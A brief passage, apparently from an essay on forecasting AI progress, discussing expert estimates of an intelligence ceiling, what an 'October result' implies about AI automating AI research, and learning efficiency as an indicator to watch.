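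Experts who put the ceiling at 10³ and 10¹⁵ times today's level could both have predicted the October result. It is evidence that AI couldn't yet take over the inventive part of AI research, and therefore that a rapid approach to the ceiling had probably not begun. Learning efficiency is probably the best question to watch for evidence of the ceiling's height, because an AI that learned thousands of times more efficiently than a human would already have passed some of the lower estimates.
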